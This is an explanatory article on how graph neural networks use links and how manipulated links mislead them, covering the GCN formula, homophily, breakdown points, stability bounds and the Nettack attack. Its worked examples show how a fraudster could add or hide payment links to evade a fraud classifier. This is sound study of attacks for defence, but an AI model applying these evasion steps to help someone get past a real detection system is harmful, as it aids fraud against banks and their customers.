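# Graph neural networks and manipulated links: why a false graph misleads them and what defends against it

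## What does a graph neural network take from the graph it is given?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, bank accounts and the payments between them, or computers and the traffic they exchange. An ordinary classifier uses each item's own record, while a GNN also uses the records of connected items, because connections often carry information that the record lacks. For example, an account with a clean history may still belong to a fraud ring, which can be detected from the payments between accounts. Researchers proposed the first such models in the 2000s. The graph convolutional network (GCN) dates from 2016 and remains the simplest one in wide use. GNNs now help to recommend products, predict the properties of molecules and forecast the weather. They are also used in fraud detection and computer security,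 where some of the people in the data benefit from misleading the model. One way to mislead it is to change the connections, and how well that works depends on how the model uses them.

### Nodes, links and the adjacency matrix

A graph consists of nodes (the items) and links (recorded connections between pairs of nodes, also called "edges"). Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. In a classification task, some nodes also have a known class, such as "fraud" or "honest", and the model predicts the class of the others.

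Take five accounts at a payment service, and put a link between two accounts whenever money has moved between them. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 have all paid one another, account 3 has also paid account 4, and account 4 has paid account 5. The adjacency matrix, usually written $A$, stores this as a table of ones and zeros:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
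| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The number of ones in a node's row is its degree, so account 3 has degree 3 and account 5 has degree 1. Suppose each account has a single feature, the number of disputed payments last month, with values 0, 0, 1, 6 and 8. Real datasets have hundreds or thousands of features per node, which form a matrix $X$ with one row per node.

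The table leaves out a good deal of information about the links. One small transfer and a thousand large ones both become a 1. Bahi's survey of the field, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), points out that a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single transaction, and that a model that merges the two kinds of link loses this difference. Some graphs also record the weights, directions, types or dates of links, but research on attacks mostly uses the plain table.

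### Message passing and the GCN formula

Almost every GNN repeats a computation called message passing. Each node's representation starts as its features. In each round, the model turns the representation of every neighbour (linked node) into a message, combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or an average, and updates the node's representation from its old value and the combined messages. After two rounds a node's representation depends on nodes up to two links away, and each further round extends this by one link. Most successful models stop after two to four rounds, according to Bahi, because repeated averaging makes all the nodes' representations alike.

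The GCN is one particular choice for these steps. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, wrote a round, or layer, as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations after $l$ rounds, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix, which gives each node a self-link, so it counts as its own neighbour and keeps part of its own record. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree, counting its self-link. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

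The same rule for a single node $i$ is easier to read:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

The sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of node $i$ plus one. The fraction is the degree normalisation. Without it, an account with a thousand partners would have a far larger total than an account with two, simply because its sum has more terms.

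With one feature, and with the weight $W$ set to 1 for simplicity, the first round gives account 4 a value of $6/3 + 1/\sqrt{12} + 8/\sqrt{6}$, or about 5.55. The first term comes from its own record and the other two from accounts 3 and 5. Account 3 rises from 1 to 1.98, almost entirely because of its link to account 4, and account 1 rises from 0 to 0.29. In the second round account 1 reaches 0.76, of which 0.50 comes through account 3 from the six disputes of account 4, with which account 1 has never dealt. A fraud team may want this, because it is how a ring is found, but it also means that account 1's score depends on a payment between accounts 3 and 4.

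A full classifier stacks two such layers and converts the final numbers into a probability for each class. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ until the predictions fit the known classes.

### Where doubt about a link would have to go

Training does not change the matrix in the middle. Kipf and Welling compute $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ once, before training begins, and every layer multiplies by it. In the example, the entry for accounts 3 and 4 is $1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.29, calculated only from the two accounts' degrees. It would be the same if the payment were genuine, if a clerk had typed the wrong account number, or if account 4 had sent the money solely to acquire a link. The zeros are also fixed, so even if accounts 1 and 5 belonged to the same person, the formula would pass nothing directly between them.

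The trained weights can't make up for this. $W$ acts on the columns of features and is the same for every node and link, so training can reduce a feature's influence everywhere but not the influence of one dubious payment. Kipf and Welling noted that their formula gives a self-link the same importance as a link to a neighbour, and they suggested a trainable number $\lambda$ to shift the balance, but $\lambda$ is also a single setting for the whole graph. Their formula also accepts weighted links, say 0.3 in place of 1, but someone has to supply those values.

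Zhang, Pal and colleagues objected early, in *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification* (2018), that models treated the graph as ground truth, although it often came from noisy data or modelling assumptions. They noted that attention, which gives each neighbour a learned weight, helps only partly because it can reduce the weight of an existing link but cannot add a missing one. Their method treats the observed graph as one random draw from a family of possible graphs. The formalism in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) sorts all pairs of nodes into linked, not linked and unknown, whereas the standard table has no unknown group. Some later models, such as the one in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2026), correct their own graph before or during training,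 but the plain GCN does not.

### Two senses of a correct graph

A graph can be correct in the sense that its links record something real, such as a payment or a citation. It can also be correct in the sense that its links help a classifier tell the classes apart. The literature often does not distinguish the two. *GaGSL* (2024), for instance, describes most GNNs as assuming that the observed structure precisely represents the underlying relationships between nodes.

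The usual measure for the second sense is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Its opposite is heterophily. Edge homophily is the share of all links that join two nodes of the same class. Node homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have its class, averaged over all nodes. If accounts 1, 2 and 3 are honest and 4 and 5 are fraudulent, four of the five links join accounts of the same class, so edge homophily is 0.8, while node homophily is 0.83. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, measured node homophily on 15 standard datasets. The citation networks that dominate attack research have high values, with 0.83 for Cora, 0.79 for PubMed and 0.71 for CiteSeer. Texas, a small graph of web pages, has a value of 0.07.

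Averaging over neighbours clearly suits homophilous graphs, but it is less clear that it must fail on heterophilous ones. Early papers blamed heterophily for the poor results of standard GNNs, but later work found that these models do well on some heterophilous graphs. What seems to matter is whether nodes of the same class have a similar mix of neighbours. In a marketplace graph where every link joins a buyer to a seller, homophily is zero, yet a node's class can be determined exactly from its neighbours. Bahi treats the question as open. There is more agreement that nodes whose surroundings differ from the graph's usual pattern cause errors. Jami and colleagues kept the model design fixed, repeatedly split the nodes at random into training and test sets, and found a real but mostly modest effect, with the homophily of the test nodes explaining between 2 and 29 per cent of the variation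 in accuracy across splits.

Whether a link is true does not determine whether it misleads the model. A clerical error that links two honest accounts is false but does no harm. A fraudster who makes real purchases from honest shops creates true links, and each one pulls the fraudster's representation towards the honest class. Bahi calls this camouflage and warns that a carelessly designed graph model can then do worse than a classifier that ignores links. Checking the ledger for errors would not reveal the problem, because every entry could be correct.

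### Who writes the graph

Some data already form a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, which has no participants with a motive to fake links. Engineers build many other graphs by applying a rule to a log. In finance, the rule may be "link two accounts if one paid the other" or "link two accounts if they used the same phone". On a review site, the rule links users to the products they reviewed, and security teams similarly turn traffic records into graphs of computers. Where the data have no natural links, a common rule links each item to the few others with the most similar features.

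The engineer chooses the settings for each such rule, such as how far back a payment still counts, but other people produce the events it records. A customer who makes a payment, logs in from a friend's phone or posts a review adds a 1 to an adjacency matrix. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring system. Accomplices can also keep a link out of the graph by never using the same device, which leaves a 0 where a 1 would have exposed them.

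This power has limits, since a fraudster can add events or refrain from them but cannot normally erase last year's payments from the bank's records or create a payment between two strangers. Much of the attack literature nevertheless lets the attacker flip any entry in the matrix. Bahi questions how realistic that freedom is in settings without a real and active opponent, but the same doubt applies to settings that have one, such as fraud.

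### The vocabulary of attacks

The basic distinction is one of timing. In an evasion attack the model is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes its predictions. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the model learns from the corrupted graph. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula. Let $G$ be the clean graph, $\hat{G}$ the attacker's version and $f_\theta$ the model with trained weights $\theta$. Written as a maximisation, the attacker solves

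$$\max_{\hat{G}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

The first $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error on the nodes that the attacker cares about, and the second measures its error on the training nodes. Setting $G' = G$ gives evasion, and setting $G' = \hat{G}$ gives poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change alters the weights as well as the input.

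Learning can also be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the training graph already contains the nodes to classify, with their features and links but not their classes. Kipf and Welling trained a model this way on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, using labels for 20 papers per topic. In inductive learning, the model has to classify nodes it has never seen, such as new customers of a payment service.

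In the transductive case, evasion is hard to separate from poisoning, because the links of the test nodes are used in training. Anyone who tampers with those links before training has tampered with the training data. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published the first study of such attacks on GNNs, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, in 2018. They argued for this reason that evasion with a frozen model is unrealistic in the transductive case, and they concentrated on attacks after which the model is retrained. Ngo, Alom and colleagues report both cases in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), a re-evaluation with more than 453,000 experiments. They train on the clean graph, change it and record the errors, then retrain on the changed graph and record the errors again. Their evasion figures therefore describe a model that was trained on the true version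 of the same graph. A bank that scores this week's new accounts with last month's model is in a somewhat different position, closer to inductive evasion.

The budget, usually $\Delta$, is the largest number of changes that the attacker may make. For an undirected graph Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the changed features and links, so that both kinds of change draw on one allowance. The condition $u<v$ counts each link once. The version in Jin and colleagues counts changed entries across the whole matrix, where one undirected link fills two entries, so equal budgets in two papers need not allow equal numbers of links. A small budget doesn't guarantee that nobody notices, either. Zügner and colleagues therefore also required the changed graph to keep a similar distribution of degrees.

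Node injection leaves the existing links alone and adds new nodes with their own links, as when someone opens new accounts. A targeted attack tries to change the predictions for particular nodes, while an untargeted attack tries to lower overall accuracy. The attacker need not control the target. Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change how the model classifies another account. This is possible for the same reason that account 4 could change the score of account 1.

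Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training data and its labels, and uses them to train a surrogate model to attack in place of the real one. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels, though Jin and colleagues allow such an attacker to see the graph and query the model for its outputs. Even the grey-box setting assumes more than a real fraudster usually knows, since fraudsters rarely see which accounts a bank has marked as fraudulent. The stronger assumptions are still useful because they show how much damage an attack could do. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack specifically against it.

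### The feature-only baseline

Any claim about damage needs something to measure it against, and the accuracy of the same GNN on the clean graph is only half of it. The other half is a classifier that never looks at links. *Language Models as Messengers* (2025) shows how close the two are. Take a two-layer GCN, delete $\hat{A}$ from both layers, and what remains is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the most ordinary kind of neural network:

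$$\sigma\big(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A} X W_0)\, W_1\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \sigma\big(\sigma(X W_0)\, W_1\big)$$

No change to the links can affect its predictions, because the links are no longer in the formula.

Kipf and Welling ran this comparison in 2016. On Cora, the feature-only model classified 55.1 per cent of the test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5 per cent. The figures were 46.5 and 70.3 per cent on CiteSeer, and 71.4 and 79.0 per cent on PubMed. Stronger models of both kinds have appeared since, but the gaps show how much accuracy the links added, and so how much an attacker could take away. If an attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by more than 26 points on Cora, or about 8 on PubMed, its user would do better to discard the links.

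On heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes tend to differ, a GNN can do worse than a model that ignores the links, even without an attack. *GRAIN* (2025) compared an MLP, which uses no links, with three typical GNNs on three homophilous and five heterophilous datasets. The MLP beat the GNNs on the strongly heterophilous graphs and came last on the homophilous ones. Fraud graphs with heavy camouflage may resemble the strongly heterophilous graphs, which is one reason Bahi urges practitioners to build a strong non-graph baseline before crediting the graph with any improvement.

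The baseline is immune to manipulated links only if its features come from a source other than the links, such as the words of a paper. A feature like "number of payments this month" comes from the same log as the links, so a fraudster who adds payments to change the graph also changes that feature.

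## Why can one false or missing link change a prediction?

A GCN gives each node a weighted average of values, so the damage from a false link depends on how far one extra value can move that average. Suppose we ignore the degree weights and score one account, the target, by the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. A positive score means fraud. (In a trained network, these values would come from the features and the learned weights.) The target's own value is −0.5, which is mildly benign, but it has two fraudulent neighbours with values of +1 each. Its score is (−0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.5, so the model flags it. Without the links, its score would be −0.5, and the model would not flag it.

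Now the account's owner pays two ordinary shops, each with a value of −1. The average becomes (−0.5 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.1, and the account passes as benign, although its record and its fraudulent partners have not changed. Hiding links also works. If the ring moves its money so that neither fraud link appears in the data, only the target's own −0.5 remains.

One change would not have been enough in this example. A single added shop gives 0.125, and hiding a single fraud link gives 0.25. In general, if $n$ values have the average $m$, then

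$$\text{adding a value } x \text{ gives } m + \frac{x-m}{n+1}, \qquad \text{removing a value } x \text{ gives } m + \frac{m-x}{n-1}.$$

Adding or removing a value shifts the average by its difference from that average, divided by roughly the number of inputs, so well-connected nodes are better protected. A target with 20 fraudulent neighbours scores 0.93, and an attacker must add 20 shops to push the score below zero, to about −0.01. To do the same by hiding links, the attacker would have to hide all 20. Zügner and colleagues began studying such attacks without knowing whether links would steady a prediction, by basing it on several nodes, or spread the damage. Both happen, depending largely on the number of neighbours. Ngo and colleagues also found this in their 2026 benchmark, where nodes with one link were far easier to attack than nodes with 14 or 15.

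### The breakdown point

The shops had ordinary values, but the target could instead add one neighbour with a value of −6. The average of −0.5, 1, 1 and −6 is −1.125, so this single link is enough to remove the flag. The median, the middle value of the sorted inputs, is 0.25, halfway between −0.5 and 1, so the account stays flagged.

| Change to the target's links | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
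| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two neighbours at −1 added | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Both fraud links hidden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One neighbour at −6 added | −1.125 | 0.25 |

Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) applied it to message passing in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. If a node has $n$ genuine inputs, counting its own value, and an attacker adds $m$ more, the share of bad inputs is $m/(n+m)$. One sufficiently extreme input can move an average arbitrarily far, so the average breaks down at $1/(n+1)$, which is a quarter for the target. The median breaks down at one half, the highest share possible for any method, because once the bad inputs match the genuine ones in number, nothing in the data shows which are which. Geisler, Zügner and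 Günnemann (2020) count replaced inputs instead of added ones in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, and in their version the breakdown point of the average falls towards zero as the number of neighbours grows.

That last result is consistent with the protection that 20 neighbours gave the target, because the breakdown point allows infinitely bad inputs, while real neighbours have limited values. With 20 fraudulent neighbours, a single added link flips the average only if the account it connects has a value below −19.5, and there may be no such account. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat the breakdown point as a worst-case proxy. They also looked at a more realistic case, in which an attack had added links to one node of a trained network. The average already lay outside the region spanned by the genuine neighbours when only about a quarter of the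 inputs were outliers.

A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a correct answer. As long as fewer than half of the inputs are bad, the median stays within the range of the genuine values, a fact used in the proof in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021). But the target's genuine values run from −0.5 to 1, a range that includes both answers, so the median can stay within it and still give the wrong one. Two ordinary shops move the median to −0.5, further than they move the average. Networks that use a median are therefore better protected against extreme neighbours than against a few plausible ones.

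### Low-degree neighbours carry more weight

The GCN multiplies each neighbour's value by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. Suppose the target's two fraudulent neighbours are also linked to each other. All three accounts then have degree 2, so every weight is 1/3 and the GCN gives the target 0.5, the same as the plain average.

Now suppose the target adds a link to a shop whose value is −1. If the target is the shop's only customer, the shop's value has a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2}$, or 0.35, and the target's score falls to 0.10. If the shop has 99 customers, the weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100}$, or 0.05, and the score falls only to 0.40. Adding two shops with one customer each lowers the score to −0.22, while it takes eleven shops with 99 customers each to make the score negative. The larger effect of shops with few links is convenient for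 an attacker, since a newly opened account has few links.

Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, derived the effect for a GCN without the nonlinear function and then tested it on the full GCN. They sorted the nodes of five graphs into ten groups by degree, added 5 per cent more links between random members of two groups, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell most when both ends of the new links had low degrees. Links between distant nodes also reduced accuracy more than links between close ones, probably because distant nodes tend to belong to different communities, and so to different classes.

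Some attacks do more damage at high-degree nodes, however. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) notes that a change at a high-degree node spreads to more nodes, which matters when a model classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, by pooling all its nodes. Degree also matters when an attacker changes features. According to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, the most damaging way to spread a fixed amount of feature change across the nodes of a simplified GCN is to give each node a share proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, since a well-connected node passes its altered features to many others.

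### Changes two steps away

A second layer lets a change travel two links, as the disputes of account 4 reached account 1 in the payment example. In the GCN without the nonlinear function, the influence of node $w$ on node $u$ after two rounds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_w}} \sum_{v} \frac{1}{\tilde d_v}$$

where $v$ runs over every node linked to both, with self-links counted. Accounts 1 and 4 both have $\tilde d = 3$, and the only node between them is account 3, with $\tilde d = 4$, so the influence is 1/12. With more layers the sum runs over longer paths, and each intermediate node divides the influence again. Extra depth lets more distant changes reach the target, but each one usually arrives weaker.

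An attacker can therefore mislead the model about an account without touching any of its links. In the plain-average example, now with two rounds, suppose the attacker can add shops only to the target's two fraudulent neighbours. Adding three shops to one and four to the other lowers their first-round values to −0.25 and −0.36, while the target's stays at 0.5. In the second round the target averages these three values and scores about −0.04. This attack takes seven links, whereas two added directly to the target would have been enough, as long as the shops had no other customers.

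Zügner and colleagues call this indirect route an influencer attack. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that, for a simplified two-layer network on a homophilous graph, a change at the target's own links always raises the target's error more than a change further away. The indirect route still matters because a bank may watch a suspect's own payments more closely than those of the suspect's partners.

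### What the sensitivity bounds say

Theorists have also asked how far a model's representations can move at most when some links change. For a GCN the argument goes layer by layer. Let $\hat A'$ be the normalised matrix after the change. Without the weights and the nonlinear function, the difference between the two outputs after two layers is

$$\hat A^2 X - \hat A'^2 X = (\hat A - \hat A')\,\hat A X + \hat A'\,(\hat A - \hat A')\,X.$$

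Each term on the right contains the change once, and neither $\hat A$ nor $\hat A'$ can lengthen a vector, so the difference is at most twice the size of the change times the size of $X$. With $L$ layers and the weights put back, this becomes

$$\|H^{(L)} - H'^{(L)}\| \;\le\; L\,\|\hat A - \hat A'\|\,\|X\| \prod_{l}\|W^{(l)}\|$$

where the norm of a weight matrix or of $\hat A - \hat A'$ is the most that it can stretch a vector. A model is more exposed if it has more layers or larger weights. The size of $\|\hat A - \hat A'\|$ depends on degrees. *ASEHybrid* (2026) includes a proof that $K$ changed links alter the normalised matrix by at most $C K/\tilde d_{\min}$, where $\tilde d_{\min}$ is the lowest degree in the graph plus one. The constant $C$ depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest degree. On Cora, where degrees run from 1 to 168, that ratio is about 85, so the guarantee is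 probably weak there.

These are worst cases, and a typical change may do much less. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, bounded the probability that a random change within a given budget moves the output beyond a threshold. The bound again grows with depth, weights and feature size. Since it limits a probability, it is useful only when it comes out below 1, which a large feature matrix can easily prevent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated the expected squared change instead. If each node simply adds up its neighbours' values, the expected change is

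$$\sum_{\{u,v\}} (K_{uu} + K_{vv}) \;+\; 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} \sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'}$$

where $K_{vv'}$ is the average product of the values at $v$ and $v'$, and $\sigma$ is +1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one. The first sum counts each changed link separately. The second runs over pairs of changed links that share a node, and it shows why attackers concentrate their changes. Two shops at −1 added to one target lower its sum by 2, a squared change of 4. Added to two different targets, they lower each sum by 1, for a total of only 2. Adding a shop and hiding a fraudulent partner also reinforce each other, because the signs of both the change and the value are opposite.

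Moving a representation a long way does not always change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 links in Cora, equal to about a fifth of the graph's total, choosing them to move the representations as far as possible without looking at the classes. The accuracy of a trained GCN fell from 80.1 to 77.9 per cent, only slightly below the 78.3 per cent after random changes. The accuracy of a simplified graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the values of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, fell from 74.9 to 56.7 per cent.

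Whether such bounds say anything useful is the subject of Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*. With fixed features and weights, a model's outputs over all possible graphs lie in a limited region, so a bound is worthless if it exceeds the size of that region. For a GIN in its standard form, their bound passes this test exactly when

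$$\delta < \frac{2\,(1 + d_{\max})}{L}$$

where $\delta$ is the norm of the change in the adjacency matrix (1 for a single link) and $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree. The authors deleted 10 per cent of the links in several ways. On Cora the bound passed easily, and for each of these deletions it would have done so at any depth up to 36 layers. On MUTAG, a set of small molecules in which no atom has more than three links, it failed at eight layers for every method. Cora's wide margin is partly a product of the comparison, because a high maximum degree also makes the region to beat very large.

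For a graph attention network, the bound in the same paper never passes, even for one changed link. The proof assumes the largest possible shift in attention at every node whose neighbours change, even when a new neighbour receives almost no attention. The failure therefore reflects a weakness in the proof and doesn't show that attention is unstable. Other results don't cover added or removed links. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026), the smoothness bound for averaging holds only while the set of links stays fixed and their weights vary. This restriction makes sense when the average excludes the node itself. A node's first link then sets its average to that neighbour's value, however small the link's weight, so the output jumps as soon as the link appears.

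Gany and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of Cora's links in several ways and measured $\delta$, the quantity in the bound, which shows how much the matrix changed. The deletion designed to cause misclassifications produced the smallest $\delta$, 3.77, against 4.23 for random deletion and 9.20 for deletion in the densely connected core. That attack depended on which nodes were close to a decision boundary, which $\delta$ does not measure.

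### Adding links compared with hiding them

In the worked example, adding and hiding links took the same number of changes, but on real homophilous graphs adding is far more powerful. The two formulas for the average show that the effect of adding or removing a neighbour depends on how much it differs from the current average. In a homophilous graph most neighbours are similar, so removing one usually changes the average little, whereas an attacker can add the most dissimilar node in the graph. The attacker also has more options when adding, since a typical node in Cora has about four links to hide and nearly 2,500 possible new partners. Hiding is limited too, because the target keeps its own record even after every link is removed. If the target's own value had been +0.5 instead of −0.5, hiding links could not have made it look benign, but adding a few shops still could have.

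To measure the difference, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN, tried every possible change of one link at every node, and counted the nodes whose predicted class could change.

| Graph | One link added | One link deleted | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% | 79.57% |
| CiteSeer | 84.66% | 13.77% | 84.66% |

The last column equals the first, so every node that could be flipped by deleting a link could also be flipped by adding one. Even a Cora node with 12 links, whose neighbours within two steps all shared its class, could be flipped. That makes real GCNs more fragile than the worked example, in which one ordinary shop was never enough to change the prediction. However, the search covered every node in the graph, and a fraudster rarely has that much choice.

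*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) examined attacks designed for particular defences and found that adding links was more effective overall than removing them, although attacks on two defences that reduce the weight of unusual neighbours relied more on deletions. Which works better can also depend on the task. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) studied models that learn representations from the links alone and found that removing links did more damage than adding them when the task was to predict missing links, presumably because existing links are the main evidence for that task.

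In the simplified homophilous setting that Zhu and colleagues studied, changing a link raises the target's error only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, either by adding a link to a node of another class or by removing one to a node of the same class. In a heterophilous graph, the rule can reverse. For example, if there are two classes, the target and a possible new neighbour each have ten links, and fewer than 40 per cent of each node's neighbours share its class, the harmful addition is a link to a node of the target's own class.

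The effect of a new link depends on what the new partner passes on. Suppose a node is linked to a partner of its own class, and three of the partner's ten neighbours also belong to that class. After one round, the partner's representation mixes four inputs from that class, including its own, with seven from the other, so the link brings in mostly evidence for the wrong class. A partner with only one or two links passes on mostly its own record, so a link to the other class is then the harmful one, as under homophily.

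Zhu and colleagues then used the attack by Zügner and colleagues to make one change per target on five real graphs, two of them not homophilous. All the successful changes were additions, except for one of the 150 on Cora. On the two graphs that were not homophilous, the attack almost always chose partners with one or two links, so the reversal for well-connected nodes never applied. Every added link joined nodes to which the GCN had given different classes. However, half of the added links on a Facebook friendship graph and about a third on a patent graph joined nodes whose true classes were the same. The GCN had already misclassified those partners, so linking two nodes of the same true class was enough to mislead it.

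## How are the most harmful link changes found for a trained model?

An attacker who may change only one link can try every possibility, as Chen and colleagues did when they counted the nodes that a single change could flip. Trying every possibility is already impractical with two links. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, and an attacker can add a link to any pair or remove the one it has. This allows 6.7 trillion attacks that change two links and more than $10^{30}$ that change five. Even if all five links have to touch one chosen paper, about $10^{15}$ combinations remain.

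In an evasion attack, the trained weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The attacker looks for the links $A'$ within the budget $\Delta$ that maximise $\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(A', X))$, the model's error on one target node or on all the nodes under attack.

Attacks on image classifiers usually solve such problems with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error rises as each pixel changes slightly. A link can't change slightly, because it is either in the graph or not. An attacker can give a link a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and take the gradient with respect to $w$, but this only measures the effect of a small change in the weight. In the plain-average example, the target scores 0.5, and a new link of weight $w$ to a shop at −1 changes this to $(1.5 - w)/(3 + w)$. The slope at $w = 0$ is −0.5, so the gradient predicts a score of 0 after one full link and −0.5 after two. The real scores are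 0.125 and −0.1. If the attacker instead hides one of the fraudulent partners, the gradient predicts 0.33 and the real score is 0.25. So for a plain average, the gradient overestimates the effect of adding links and underestimates the effect of removing them, especially at nodes with few links.

Trained networks have nonlinear layers, which make the errors in gradient estimates worse. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true change in loss and found that for some links the two had opposite signs. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) add that a gradient treats each link separately, so it misses cases where two changes that each lower the model's error raise it when made together.

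### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues' 2018 attack, Nettack, calculates the exact effect of each possible link change instead of using gradients. It does this on a surrogate model simple enough to make the calculation fast.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the class scores of all the nodes are $\hat{A}^2 X W$. The attacker trains $W$ on the clean graph and keeps it fixed. $XW$ is then a fixed table with a row for each node and a column for each class, and a link change affects only $\hat{A}^2$. If $r_c$ is the target's score for class $c$, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is its class before the attack, the attacker tries to raise

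$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} r_c \;-\; r_{c_{\text{old}}}$$

This is the lead of the best rival class over the old one. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The score of a possible link change is the value of $\mathcal{L}_s$ after that change. Recalculating $\hat{A}^2$ for every candidate would be slow, but changing the link between nodes $m$ and $n$ affects only their degrees and the two-step paths through them. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time.

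The payment example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the owner of account 4 wants to lower the account's value after two rounds. That value replaces $\mathcal{L}_s$ here. All weights are again set to 1, and there is no nonlinear function.

| Change to account 4's links | Value after two rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| Hide the link to account 5 | 2.52 |
| Add a link to account 1 or 2 | 4.18 |
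| Hide the link to account 3 | 7.00 |

Nettack makes the best single change, hiding the link to account 5, and then scores all the candidates again on the new graph. Adding a link to account 1 is now the best option and lowers the value to 1.91. Hiding the link to account 3 would raise it to 6, because account 4 would be left with only its own six disputes. Nettack repeats this until the budget runs out. This greedy search can miss two changes that help only in combination. Hiding a link comes first here because account 5 has the most disputes and only two new partners are available. In a large homophilous graph, the attacker usually does better by adding a link.

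Nettack can also change features, such as the words in a paper's abstract, and at each step it makes either a link change or a feature change, whichever scores higher. One of its rules allows a new word only if it tends to occur with the words already in the abstract. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks.

### The degree test

Nettack considers only link changes that keep the graph's degree distribution close to the original. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The test fits one power law to the original degrees, one to the changed degrees and one to both sets together. It then compares how well they fit:

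$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{changed}) - \ell(\text{both together})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a curve fits the data. $\Lambda$ is near zero when one curve describes both sets as well as two separate curves do. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level would detect a difference only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004, a limit that two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 95 per cent of the time.

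That is less demanding than it sounds, because the original and changed graphs share nearly all their links and so are not independent samples. In the experiments, the attack still succeeded under the constraint, while without it $\Lambda$ grew with every change.

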